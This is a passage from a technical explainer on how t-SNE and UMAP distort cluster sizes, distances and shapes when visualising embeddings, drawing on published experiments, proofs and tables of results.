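where r is the reduced repulsion weight. If r is tiny, this target is close to 1 for every link, strong or weak, and 0 for every unlinked pair. The table applies it to the three neighbours from the worked example, with r = 0.00028.

| Distance in the full space | t-SNE probability (width 1) | UMAP weight | Affinity that UMAP aims for on the screen |
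|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.9993 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.998 |

UMAP computes weights for the three neighbours but then pulls all of them as close as it can, so the layout depends mostly on which points are linked, not on the weights. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by inverting the weights on the roundworm data, so that the most distant of a point's k neighbours had the strongest link and the nearest had the weakest. The picture stayed much the same, and they judged it slightly better.

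In t-SNE, as in UMAP, the choice of neighbours matters a lot, but fine differences between their affinities hardly matter. Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's Gaussian affinities for MNIST with a simple rule that links two points if either is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours and gives all links equal strength. The result was almost identical to the usual picture.

### UMAP as t-SNE with more attraction

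If the affinities matter so little, something else must make UMAP's clusters usually tighter than t-SNE's. Böhm and colleagues examined the balance of attraction and repulsion. They ran t-SNE with the exaggeration factor on throughout, instead of only during the early steps. At a factor of about 4, t-SNE's picture of MNIST looked very much like UMAP's, with small clusters and plenty of white space. They found the same resemblance on simulated data and the eight other real datasets they tried. The match is approximate, since the best factor varied between datasets and was between 4 and 15 for most of them.

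They also tested whether negative sampling was the cause. On 6,000 MNIST images, they raised the number of random points per pull from 5 to 500 and then to 2,000. The layout grew and the white space between clusters shrank, as expected from stronger repulsion. When they reduced the strength of each push in proportion, so total repulsion stayed constant, the layout did not change. They then wrote a version of UMAP that computes all the repulsion without sampling. It resembled ordinary UMAP only when they cut the repulsion to 0.0001 of its published strength. At 0.01 it resembled t-SNE, and at full strength the dots were spread out even more than in t-SNE.

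These experiments are evidence against the idea that UMAP's pictures look the way they do because of its mathematical theory. Böhm and colleagues call the tight clusters "a serendipitous consequence" of the sampling, but stress that they are not criticising the pictures. Damrich and Hamprecht suggest, more tentatively, that UMAP works well because its weakened repulsion happens to be about as strong in total as its attraction. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images of digits and clothes and from measurements of cells, not from neural network embeddings. However, the derivation of the weakened repulsion does not depend on the kind of data, so it should apply to those embeddings too.

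Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) later made the connection exact in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*. In t-SNE, the sum Z changes with the layout. They showed that negative sampling acts as if Z were fixed at the number of pairs divided by m. For MNIST this is about 490 million, on the order of a hundred times the value that t-SNE reaches. No pair can add more than 1 to the sum, so the layout can approach such a large total only by moving linked dots much closer together. By varying the fixed number in their own version of the method, they could produce pictures like t-SNE's, pictures like UMAP's, and a range in between. They recommend looking at several, because a feature that appears in just one may be an artefact.

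Increasing the attraction between points preserves fewer of their neighbours. Böhm and colleagues measured how many of each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its 15 nearest on the screen. For MNIST, ordinary t-SNE kept 34 per cent. The figure fell to 12 per cent with an exaggeration factor of 4, which was about the same as UMAP, and to 6 per cent with a factor of 30. The digits still separate well because most of the new neighbours are images of the same digit.

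Strong attraction can reveal gradual change that t-SNE breaks up. Böhm and colleagues simulated 20 round clusters in 50 dimensions, arranged along a line. Starting from random positions and without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters in no particular order. With an exaggeration factor of 30, it showed the line, but the individual clusters almost disappeared. They recommend t-SNE with its standard settings for fine clusters and local neighbourhoods, and suggest UMAP or a higher exaggeration factor for continuous structure.

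PCA's axes have a meaning in the full space, but the horizontal and vertical directions in a t-SNE or UMAP plot do not, as McInnes and colleagues acknowledge for UMAP. The table describes how the three methods work in practice, so its UMAP row uses the derived objective rather than the published one.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The greatest possible share of the total variance, and with it the large differences along the widest directions | All variation along the directions it drops, including small differences that separate groups |
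| t-SNE | Which points are close neighbours, with the nearest counting most | The absolute scale of distances around each point, and nearly all differences in distance among points that are not neighbours |
| UMAP | Which pairs of points have a link in the nearest-neighbour graph | The absolute scale around each point, most of the difference between strong and weak links, and how far apart unlinked points are |

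## What the Distill experiments showed about size, distance, noise and shape

The look of a finished t-SNE picture is hard to predict from the method's formulas. In their Distill guide, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets, so they knew in advance what a correct picture should show. Most of the figures place the original points beside t-SNE layouts at several perplexities between 2 and 100. Some of the datasets are already two-dimensional, so t-SNE could have copied them exactly. Any distortion in those layouts must come from the method or its settings, not from a lack of dimensions.

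### Settings and unfinished runs

The simplest dataset has two well-separated clusters of 50 points each in a plane. At perplexities between 5 and 50, t-SNE shows both clusters, although their shapes vary widely. At perplexity 2, the plot mostly shows small clumps, because each point is strongly tied to only about two others and very little holds each cluster together as a whole.

At perplexity 100, the two clusters merge. Each point has only 99 neighbors, so all the probabilities become equal and the affinities no longer distinguish the two clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues added a correction in October 2016, after van der Maaten pointed out the problem.

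These layouts had all run for 5,000 steps, long enough for the dots to settle. The guide also shows runs at perplexity 30 that stopped after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and in these the clusters look like single points or thin lines. t-SNE normally starts with all the dots almost on top of one another. As the layout expands, the difference between the clusters grows faster than the differences inside them, which probably explains why each cluster stays narrow for a while. If a t-SNE picture contains "pinched" shapes like these, the run most likely stopped too early. The number of steps needed varies with the data, so the only safe rule is to wait until the layout stops changing.

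### The size of a cluster

In another two-dimensional dataset, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size. t-SNE fits the width of each Gaussian to the data, which removes absolute scale, so both clusters produced nearly the same affinities. Wattenberg and colleagues conclude that the size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot, meaning its extent on the screen and not its number of points, means nothing.

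A cluster's size in the picture does depend on how many points it contains, because every dot repels every other and more dots need more room. In *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021) examined t-SNE pictures of immune cells, in which each vector records the activity of a cell's genes. The 2,861 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from lung tumours took up much less space than the 9,217 from blood, although the two groups varied by a comparable amount. In genetic data from UK Biobank, a health study in which 94 per cent of participants describe themselves as white, t-SNE and UMAP gave that group a disproportionate share of the picture, and the clusters of Asian and Black participants were barely visible.

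A large island in a map of word embeddings therefore mostly indicates that the vocabulary contains many words of that kind. It is not evidence that the network represents those words as especially varied.

### The distance between clusters

Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points each so that one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, t-SNE drew all three clusters about equally far apart. At perplexity 50, the plot gave a good sense of the real arrangement.

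That success depends on the number of points per cluster. Call the two close clusters A and B, and the distant one C. A point in A has only 49 other points in its cluster, too few for a perplexity of 50, so the program has to widen the point's Gaussian until it covers part of B, but not so far that it reaches C. The same happens for points in B. Points in both clusters therefore contribute to the attraction between A and B, while only the points in C contribute to the attraction between C and the other two. At perplexity 30, every point has enough neighbours in its own cluster. The affinities between clusters are then practically zero, and repulsion alone spaces three clusters of equal size roughly evenly.

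With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. Each point had 199 others in its own cluster, enough for even a perplexity of 100 without drawing on other clusters. (With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 100 had also shown the arrangement correctly, but drew one cluster much too small.) If 10,000 words form groups of several hundred each, the usual perplexity of 30 will not capture how far apart the groups are. Raising it may not help either, because real groups differ in size and perplexity is a single setting for the whole dataset.

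The guide warns that distances between well-separated clusters "may mean nothing", which is more cautious than its warning about size. In one of its pictures, the distances were meaningful. A viewer of unfamiliar data can't tell from the picture alone whether the perplexity suited the clusters, but can measure the distances between the cluster means in the full space.

### Clumps in random data

Wattenberg and colleagues tested t-SNE on data with no structure, using 500 random points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. At perplexity 2, the layout seemed to contain dramatic clusters.

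With a spread of 1 in each dimension, two such points are typically about 14 apart, and the nearest of a point's 499 neighbours is at about 11.5. The nearest neighbour is only about a fifth closer than an average point, and only by chance. At perplexity 2, t-SNE narrows the Gaussian until a few points receive nearly all the probability, even if they are only slightly closer than the rest. It then pulls these accidental neighbours together and pushes everything else away. Similar clumps appeared at low perplexities in many of the guide's other examples, so a viewer who finds many small clusters at a low perplexity should first suspect that the setting produced them.

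At perplexity 30, the clumps disappeared and the dots covered the picture almost evenly. In the full space, nearly all of the vectors have lengths between 8 and 12, so the middle of the cloud is empty and the points lie close to the surface of a sphere, with roughly equal spaces between them. The even spread looks wrong because people imagine a Gaussian as dense in the middle, as it is in a plot of the first two coordinates. Wattenberg and colleagues consider the t-SNE picture more accurate than any linear projection could be. That is fair for the spacing, but the picture also has a rim, and the points on it are no different from the others in the full space.

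### Shapes that come through

t-SNE does not destroy every shape. In one test, the data formed a long cloud in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/i along coordinate i, so the second coordinate varied half as much as the first. At high enough perplexities the elongated shape was easy to see, while at low ones meaningless clumps obscured it. PCA would handle this cloud well without any setting to adjust, since the first two coordinates hold 77 per cent of the variance.

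Another test used two parallel lines of 75 points each, with a little noise. Over a range of perplexities, t-SNE drew two long clusters that looked nearly right, except that the lines curved slightly outwards. Wattenberg and colleagues attribute the curve to t-SNE's tendency to expand dense regions. A point in the middle of a line has neighbours on both sides, while a point at the end has them on one side only, so the same number of neighbours extends about twice as far along the line. t-SNE therefore gives the end point a Gaussian about twice as wide and treats the same gap as smaller there than in the middle.

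The most instructive case is a tight group inside a wide one. Each group had 75 points in 50 dimensions, and both had the same centre, but one was 50 times as spread out as the other. At perplexity 30, t-SNE correctly placed the tight group inside the wide one but made it far too large. At perplexity 50, the wide group formed a ring around the tight one. From this picture alone, a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the outer points lie along a closed curve.

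The ring results from the distances between points in 50 dimensions. If the wide group has a spread of 1 in each dimension, its points lie about √50, or 7.1, from the centre, but typically 10 from one another. Nearly every outer point is therefore closer to the whole tight group than to any other member of its own group. Its affinities are almost entirely with the tight group, which pulls it inwards, while the outer dots push one another apart. Together, these forces produce a ring. Being "inside" a group therefore has an unfamiliar meaning in 50 dimensions, because the points surrounding a centre can be closer to it than to each other.

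The last examples are closed curves in three dimensions. Two linked rings appeared as separate loops at low perplexities, and some connection between them appeared only at high ones. For a trefoil knot, the simplest kind of knot, the guide shows five runs at perplexity 2. Two produced a circle, which correctly shows that the curve is closed, and the other three broke the curve in different places. At perplexity 2, each point has strong ties only to the points just before and after it, so the affinities don't describe how the curve crosses itself. A circle fits these affinities well, but the layout can tangle as it forms, and neighbours that end up far apart attract each other too weakly to repair a break. Five runs at perplexity 50 gave the same picture apart from rotations and reflections.

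However, a shape that appears in repeated runs may still not be real. The ring around the tight group follows from the affinities, so repeating the run at the same perplexity may well produce it again, and changing the perplexity is the better test in this case.

### Which warnings apply to UMAP

*Understanding UMAP*, a similar guide that Coenen and Pearce wrote for Google's People + AI Research group, repeats most of the Distill warnings with only small changes. The settings strongly affect the result, cluster sizes mean nothing, and distances between clusters are likely to be meaningless. Random data can form false clusters, especially at a low neighbour count. Because UMAP's results also depend on chance, Coenen and Pearce recommend several runs with different settings.

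The warnings about size and distance apply to UMAP for the same reason as to t-SNE. UMAP also discards absolute scale, and its graph often has no links between separate clusters to show how far apart they are.

Coenen and Pearce found that UMAP and t-SNE performed very similarly on the Distill-style toy datasets, except that UMAP could not separate a tight cluster from a wide one around it, especially in many dimensions. They suggest that UMAP links points of the inner cluster to points of the outer one and so blends the two. The distances in the 50-dimensional example support this explanation, because with UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, nearly all of an outer point's neighbours would be in the tight group of 75. The affinities are the same in t-SNE, but it keeps the groups apart, probably because its repulsion is much stronger.

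Coenen and Pearce also write that UMAP tends to preserve global structure, meaning the large-scale arrangement of the data, better than t-SNE does, and they credit its theoretical foundations. Their main illustration is the skeleton of a woolly mammoth, which they represent by 50,000 points in three dimensions and flatten to two. UMAP kept adjacent parts of the skeleton together and gave similar pictures from run to run. t-SNE spread the parts out, placed them differently in each run, and showed the overall form only at a perplexity of about 1,000. Coenen and Pearce still warn that distances between clusters in a UMAP plot are not meaningful, so their claim covers which clusters lie near each other but not how far apart they are.

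The t-SNE and UMAP pictures of the mammoth might differ because of their starting positions, which weakens the comparison. UMAP's standard program begins with a layout computed from its graph. The guide does not state how the t-SNE runs began, but their variation suggests random starting positions.

### Starting positions

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, tested that possibility by running t-SNE and UMAP from both random and informative starting positions. They sampled 7,000 points from a circle, added noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the radius, and left all other settings at their defaults. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Both pictures improved greatly when t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from its usual Laplacian eigenmaps, an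 older method that computes positions from a neighbour graph. On this dataset, PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps had already recovered the circle before t-SNE or UMAP moved any points.

The initial layout has so much influence because both methods mainly pull close neighbours together. Two halves of a cluster that begin on opposite sides of the screen may never join. Two separate clusters have almost no affinity, so neither method does much to move them into the right order. For the same reason, a correct initial arrangement tends to survive.

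Kobak and Linderman then reanalysed three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each, which Becht and colleagues had used in 2019 to argue for UMAP. The table names each collection after the researchers who published it. The first three columns of numbers show the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the screen. The last three show how well layouts of random subsamples matched the layout of the full dataset, averaged over three subsamples of 200,000 cells.

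| Method and start | Distances: Samusik | Distances: Wong | Distances: Han | Repeatability: Samusik | Repeatability: Wong | Repeatability: Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

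Changing the starting positions affected the distances much more than changing the method. UMAP with its usual start did better on two datasets and t-SNE with a PCA start did better on the third, while both did poorly from random positions. Kobak and Linderman concluded that there was no evidence that UMAP itself preserved global structure better than t-SNE. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because UMAP's usual start differs from the PCA start used for t-SNE. The runs from random positions do not have that problem, and they show no consistent advantage for either method.

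An informative start places the same clusters in roughly the same positions each time, so the final pictures tend to agree whether or not the arrangement is right. UMAP's repeatability on the mammoth is therefore weak evidence that it represents the global structure correctly. Even the best correlation of distances in the table, 0.70, leaves about half of the variation in distance unexplained, and 0.30 leaves 91 per cent. A good start makes the global layout less arbitrary, but distances in a t-SNE or UMAP picture are still not to scale.

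The claim for UMAP predates this test. Damrich and Hamprecht trace it to the paper that introduced UMAP and contrast it with Kobak and Linderman's explanation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository of Coenen and Pearce's guide to November 2019, so the guide could not have taken the 2021 result into account. A copy of the guide from February 2025 still contained the claim.

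Not every UMAP program starts from an informative layout, either. The interactive figures in Coenen and Pearce's guide use *umap-js*, a JavaScript version of UMAP that starts from random positions. According to its documentation, the usual start requires computations that are hard to do efficiently in JavaScript, and the results are comparable for smaller datasets. The Embedding Projector probably uses umap-js too, since it also runs in a browser and Coenen helped bring UMAP to it, according to *Interactive Visualizations*, a page in the manual of the standard Python program, umap-learn. If so, the Projector's UMAP layouts lack the informative start that best explains UMAP's reputation for preserving global structure.

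A random start can also produce gaps that a reader could mistake for real ones. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes a rerun of UMAP on blood cell data, with the points starting at random positions. Natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, split into two groups on opposite sides of a large cluster of other cells. The two groups shared many neighbours in the full space, so the gap between them was artificial. UMAP's usual start had placed the natural killer cells next to the T cells, and many of them did have T cells as neighbours in the full space.

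### Better layouts from t-SNE

The simplest remedy for t-SNE is to start from the first two principal components. The program first shrinks the PCA layout to a standard deviation of 0.0001, the same as for a typical random start, so that the dots can still move freely. This changes only where the search begins, not the score that t-SNE minimises. Kobak and Linderman recommended making informative starts the default, and by 2024 most t-SNE programs started from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*.

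A user can also combine the usual perplexity of 30 with a much larger one, about 1 per cent of the number of points. The smaller value preserves fine detail, and the larger one creates attraction between related clusters that would otherwise have almost none. Raising the learning rate from the common default of 200 to the number of points divided by 12 helps large layouts settle within the usual number of steps. The learning rate controls how far the dots move at each step. For 10,000 word embeddings, the perplexities would be 30 and 100, and the learning rate would be 833.

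With hundreds of thousands of points, t-SNE takes too long to run at a perplexity of 1 per cent of the number of points. One can instead apply the recipe to a random sample, place each remaining point near its closest neighbours in the sample, and use the result as the starting layout for a run on the full dataset. An exaggeration factor of about 4 throughout that run keeps the clusters from expanding into one another.

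These remedies can fail for a rare but very distinct group. Such a group contributes little to the total variance, so the first two principal components may place it in the middle of the picture. A large perplexity can make this worse, because the group has too few members to supply that many neighbors and its points become tied to unrelated clusters. The group can stay in the middle even though it is far from everything else in the full space.

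### Restoring density

A better initial layout doesn't correct cluster sizes, because t-SNE and UMAP remove differences in density when they compute affinities. Narayan and colleagues added a term to the objective function to account for density, which turns t-SNE into den-SNE and UMAP into densMAP.

Both begin by computing a local radius for each point:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² / Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

The local radius is the average squared distance from point i to its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. densMAP uses UMAP's link weights in place of pᵢⱼ. For a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 and t-SNE probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, the local radius is about 1.7. If the neighbours move to 10, 20 and 30, the probabilities stay the same but the local radius rises to about 166, so it preserves the difference in scale that the probabilities lose.

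The program computes a similar radius for each dot on the screen and compares the two sets of radii. With C as the original score of t-SNE or UMAP, the new score is

C − λ · corr(log R on the screen, log R in the full space)

The correlation is highest when points in sparse regions of the full space also have distant neighbours on the screen, and the weight λ sets how much the correlation counts. The default λ is 0.1 for den-SNE and 2 for densMAP. Both programs run the ordinary method first and add the density term only in the later steps, after the clusters have formed.

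Narayan and colleagues scored the pictures by R², the share of the variation in log local radius that a picture reproduces. On the lung cancer data, R² rose from 0.004 with t-SNE to 0.650 with den-SNE, and from 0.045 with UMAP to 0.590 with densMAP. High scores are unsurprising, because the new methods optimise something very close to R². But a more independent measure, which counts the dots within a fixed distance of each dot, gave nearly the same result for den-SNE, at 0.657 against 0.023 for t-SNE. On MNIST, the new pictures showed the digit 1 as a much smaller cluster than the other digits. It is also smaller in the full space, which makes sense because people have fewer ways of writing a 1.

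Users still cannot tell from the plot how many times wider one cluster is than another. A correlation of logarithms is perfect whenever the screen radius is proportional to some power of the true radius, and the program does not fix that power. If the power were one half, a cluster ten times as wide as another in the full space would appear only about three times as wide. The density term also does not correct the gaps between clusters, because the local radius depends only on close neighbours.

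The density term can also conflict with the original score, since a layout that shows density well may show neighbours less well. Narayan and colleagues report that their methods largely matched or improved on the originals in tests of clustering and distances, but that changing λ visibly changes the compromise. umap-learn's *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP* uses a weight of 0.1 on pictures of clothes. The result looks very much like ordinary UMAP, with the bags slightly more diffuse and the trousers slightly denser. On the largest dataset that Narayan and colleagues timed, with 250,000 points, the density term added about 30 per cent to the running time for den-SNE and 20 per cent for densMAP.

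The Embedding Projector offers neither den-SNE nor densMAP. To check whether a network represents one group of words more tightly than another, a user can compute the average distance from each word to its nearest neighbours directly from the embedding file and compare the two groups.

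## Clusters and outliers

A t-SNE picture with the wrong sizes and distances is still useful if each island on the screen is a separate group in the full space. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE draws well-separated groups as islands, though under settings that differ from the usual ones. However, an island does not always come from a well-separated group.

### Guarantees for clustered data

The proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening phase of a t-SNE run. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the number of points in the dataset and m the number in the cluster. That is a tenth of the affinity they would have if each point's probability were spread equally over its cluster. They also assume that all the dots start close together on the screen and that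 the exaggeration factor times the step size is about n/10. Under these assumptions, each cluster contracts exponentially to a small ball on the screen. The ball is smaller when the cluster's points have less affinity with other clusters.

Two clusters could still contract to the same place, which Linderman and Steinerberger considered extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by tracking the centres of the clusters. Their conditions concern distances. For some positive number γ, each cluster must have a typical squared distance b such that:

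- inside the cluster, every squared distance is at least b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51 per cent of the cluster within a squared distance of b;
- between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of their two values of b.

With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 points, two points from different clusters must be at least 1.39 times as far apart as typical points in the same cluster. If the data meet these conditions, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that every dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot outside its cluster as from any dot inside it.

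For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the points lie about √d from their own centre. In 10,000 dimensions, these distances are about 10 and 100, so the two clusters occupy almost the same region. A random linear projection would need a separation on the order of 100.

The table compares the settings in the proofs with those of ordinary programs, for n points in k clusters.

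| | Linderman and Steinerberger | Arora and colleagues | Ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration factor | About n/10 | Much more than k²√n ln n and much less than n | 12 |
| Step size | About 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Width of each point's Gaussian | Any that gives the required affinities | √γ/2 times the distance to the nearest neighbour | Set by the perplexity, usually 30 |
| When the run ends | After early exaggeration | After early exaggeration | After several hundred more steps without exaggeration |

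Some of these differences are harmless. In Linderman and Steinerberger's result, only the product of exaggeration and step size matters, and the usual exaggeration of 12 and step size of 200 satisfy their condition up to roughly 20,000 points. But Arora and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a dataset of 10,000 points in 10 clusters, because the exaggeration factor would have to be both far above 92,000 and far below 10,000.

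Perplexity is a bigger obstacle, because Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires every pair of points in a cluster to have a positive affinity. At perplexity 30, with 90 neighbours per point, at least 82 per cent of the pairs in a cluster of 1,000 points have an affinity of zero. Arora and colleagues say a sensible perplexity is roughly the size of the expected clusters.

In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked both sets of conditions on real data. At the default perplexity, 48 per cent of within-cluster pairs in a standard collection of digit images violated Linderman and Steinerberger's assumption, as did 23 per cent in a collection of photographed objects. No dataset satisfied the assumption at any perplexity from 5 to 500, and none satisfied Arora and colleagues' conditions for any γ tested. Even the sample of MNIST digits that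 Linderman and Steinerberger used as an illustration failed. However, t-SNE separates the MNIST digits well. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so these failures show only that the theorems do not explain most of t-SNE's success.

Linderman and Steinerberger also found that strongly exaggerated t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering, a method that groups points by the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their affinities. They caution against using either method to confirm the other. This is an easy mistake to make because a clustering program's output and a t-SNE plot look like independent evidence.

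### Adding the same amount to every squared distance

Both proofs start from clustered data and end with a picture, but a viewer has only the picture and must infer the data from it. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that the viewer cannot recover how strongly the data are clustered, because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances between data points.

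Suppose every squared distance grows by C. The numerator of p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(|xᵢ − xⱼ|² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²)

Every term in the denominator gains the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels and the probabilities for any given width are unchanged. The perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so the search for σᵢ stops at the same width. The affinities are therefore unchanged, and so is the score of every possible layout.

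Data with these distances always exist. Moving each point √(C/2) along its own new axis produces them, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two points grows by C/2 + C/2 = C.

A small example shows how much this can hide. Take two clusters in which any two points are 1 apart if they belong to the same cluster and 3 apart if they do not. The silhouette score measures the strength of the clustering from −1 to 1. For one point it is

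(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score of a dataset is the average over all points. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes 1 and 9 into 101 and 109.

| | Original data | With 100 added to every squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
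| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| t-SNE picture from the same start | Two islands | The same two islands |

In the second dataset, points in different clusters are only 4 per cent further apart than points in the same cluster, but the picture does not show this.

### Impostors and near-identical data

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset whose clusters have at least two points each, and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as high and for which t-SNE has exactly the same stationary layouts at every perplexity. A layout is stationary if the forces on every dot balance, and a run settles into such a layout if it continues long enough. For two clusters of equal size, one layout with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is the best possible for a series of datasets whose own scores take every value between 0 and 1.

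It is easy to build an impostor dataset, meaning one that produces nearly the same t-SNE plot as a different dataset. Bergam and colleagues made one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. The distances between the impostor's points were nearly equal, but its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's.

Their other main theorem shows that, conversely, similar datasets can produce different pictures. For any two pictures that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points and the same perplexity, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The proof uses the fact that t-SNE also ignores absolute scale. Shrinking any dataset until all its distances are tiny, then adding 1 to every squared distance, leaves the picture unchanged but puts all the points almost exactly 1 apart. Every picture that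 t-SNE can produce therefore also comes from some set of almost equidistant points. In an experiment with 200 such points, changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent gave strikingly different pictures. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) links both this instability and the collapse to a single spot, which Li and Mossel proved, to symmetries of t-SNE's score.

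Many people run PCA before t-SNE to reduce the number of dimensions. This breaks the exact invariance but doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still got similar pictures from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

Adding a constant to every unsquared distance leaves UMAP's weights unchanged, because they depend on dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ, the distance to a neighbour minus the distance to the nearest neighbour. Adding a constant to the squared distances does change the weights, but every point keeps the same neighbours, and UMAP's layout depends mostly on those. Consistent with this, when Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and the impostor, the clusters were in different positions but otherwise looked much the same.

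### When ignoring the constant helps

t-SNE's picture of an impostor is not obviously wrong. Adding a constant preserves the order of all the distances, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours, and in the small example those neighbours all come from the point's own cluster. The impostor has hardly any clusters by the silhouette score, but Yang and colleagues define data as clusterable if high affinities are much more common within clusters than between them. The impostor has the same affinities as the original, so it is just as clusterable by this definition.

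Sometimes, though, a viewer would want t-SNE to ignore the constant. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance may filter out high-dimensional noise, as earlier work had suggested. Suppose the two clusters at distances 1 and 3 are real, but each vector also has 10,000 coordinates of noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. The noise adds about 100 to every squared distance, and this amount typically varies by only 1.4 from pair to pair. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, as it did for the impostor. But the squared distances, now about 101 within clusters and 109 between them, still differ by several times that variation, so t-SNE can recover the two groups, and its picture is more informative than the score. In a similar test, Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more uniform, but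 the picture stayed essentially the same.

The picture cannot show whether the common part of the distances is noise or something the network uses. If the network uses it, vectors in different groups are nearly as similar as vectors in the same group, and a small change in the vectors could mix the groups. The Embedding Projector may make such a change itself, because its random reduction to 200 dimensions has a typical error of 10 per cent in squared distances, more than the 8 per cent difference between 101 and 109.

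### One added point

Clusters can also disappear from a picture. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE picture but remained visible in a PCA view. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The added point has this effect because it is much closer to every other point than those points are to each other. If each cluster has a spread of 1 in every dimension and the centres are 20 apart, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart and two points in different clusters about 66. The added point, at the mean of the dataset, is only about 46 from each of them. With 400 points and a perplexity of 30, it receives about half of each point's probability. To still reach the required perplexity, the program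 has to widen the Gaussians, which raises the other cluster's share of the probability from almost none to about a tenth. All the dots are now attracted to the added point, and dots in different clusters also attract each other.

The effect is stronger at lower perplexities. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at perplexity 1, adding one point can make the t-SNE outputs of two datasets indistinguishable, even though one dataset has a silhouette score of 0.42 and the other has no clusters. Nobody would choose a perplexity of 1, so the experiments at ordinary settings matter more than this theorem.

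Bergam and colleagues also tested the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa (Liu and others, 2019) had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers each. This attack took 220 added points rather than one. They made each point by dividing the articles into two groups with a clustering program, then averaging the centre of one group with ten random articles. The added points roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the picture, measured against their true topics. On the Gaussian data, UMAP resisted a single added point better than t-SNE did, though several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

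A user who adds the average of all word vectors to the file as a reference point would accidentally distort the t-SNE plot. It is better to leave averages out of the t-SNE input.

### Clusters missed in ordinary data

Bergam and colleagues' evidence about clusters comes from worst cases that they built deliberately. These include the impostors, the almost equidistant points, the added points and the BBC test, although its articles were real. The cases prove that there are limits to what a picture can guarantee, but they do not show how often pictures of unaltered data mislead. In ordinary use, the most likely false clusters are probably the clumps that t-SNE makes out of noise at low perplexity.

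t-SNE can miss clusters in real, unaltered data. Yang and colleagues present five such datasets, in which affinities are mostly between points in the same cluster but the t-SNE plots do not show those clusters.

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | What t-SNE showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (a standard classification dataset) | 58,000 | 9 | A diamond full of small groups |
| IJCNN (data from ten engines) | 126,701 | 22 | A diamond full of small groups |
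| Tomoradar (radar profiles of forests) | 120,024 | 8,192 | A diamond full of small groups |
| Flow cytometry (measurements of cells) | 1,000,000 | 17 | Nearly a single ball |
| Higgs (simulated particle collisions) | 11,000,000 | 28 | A hairball |

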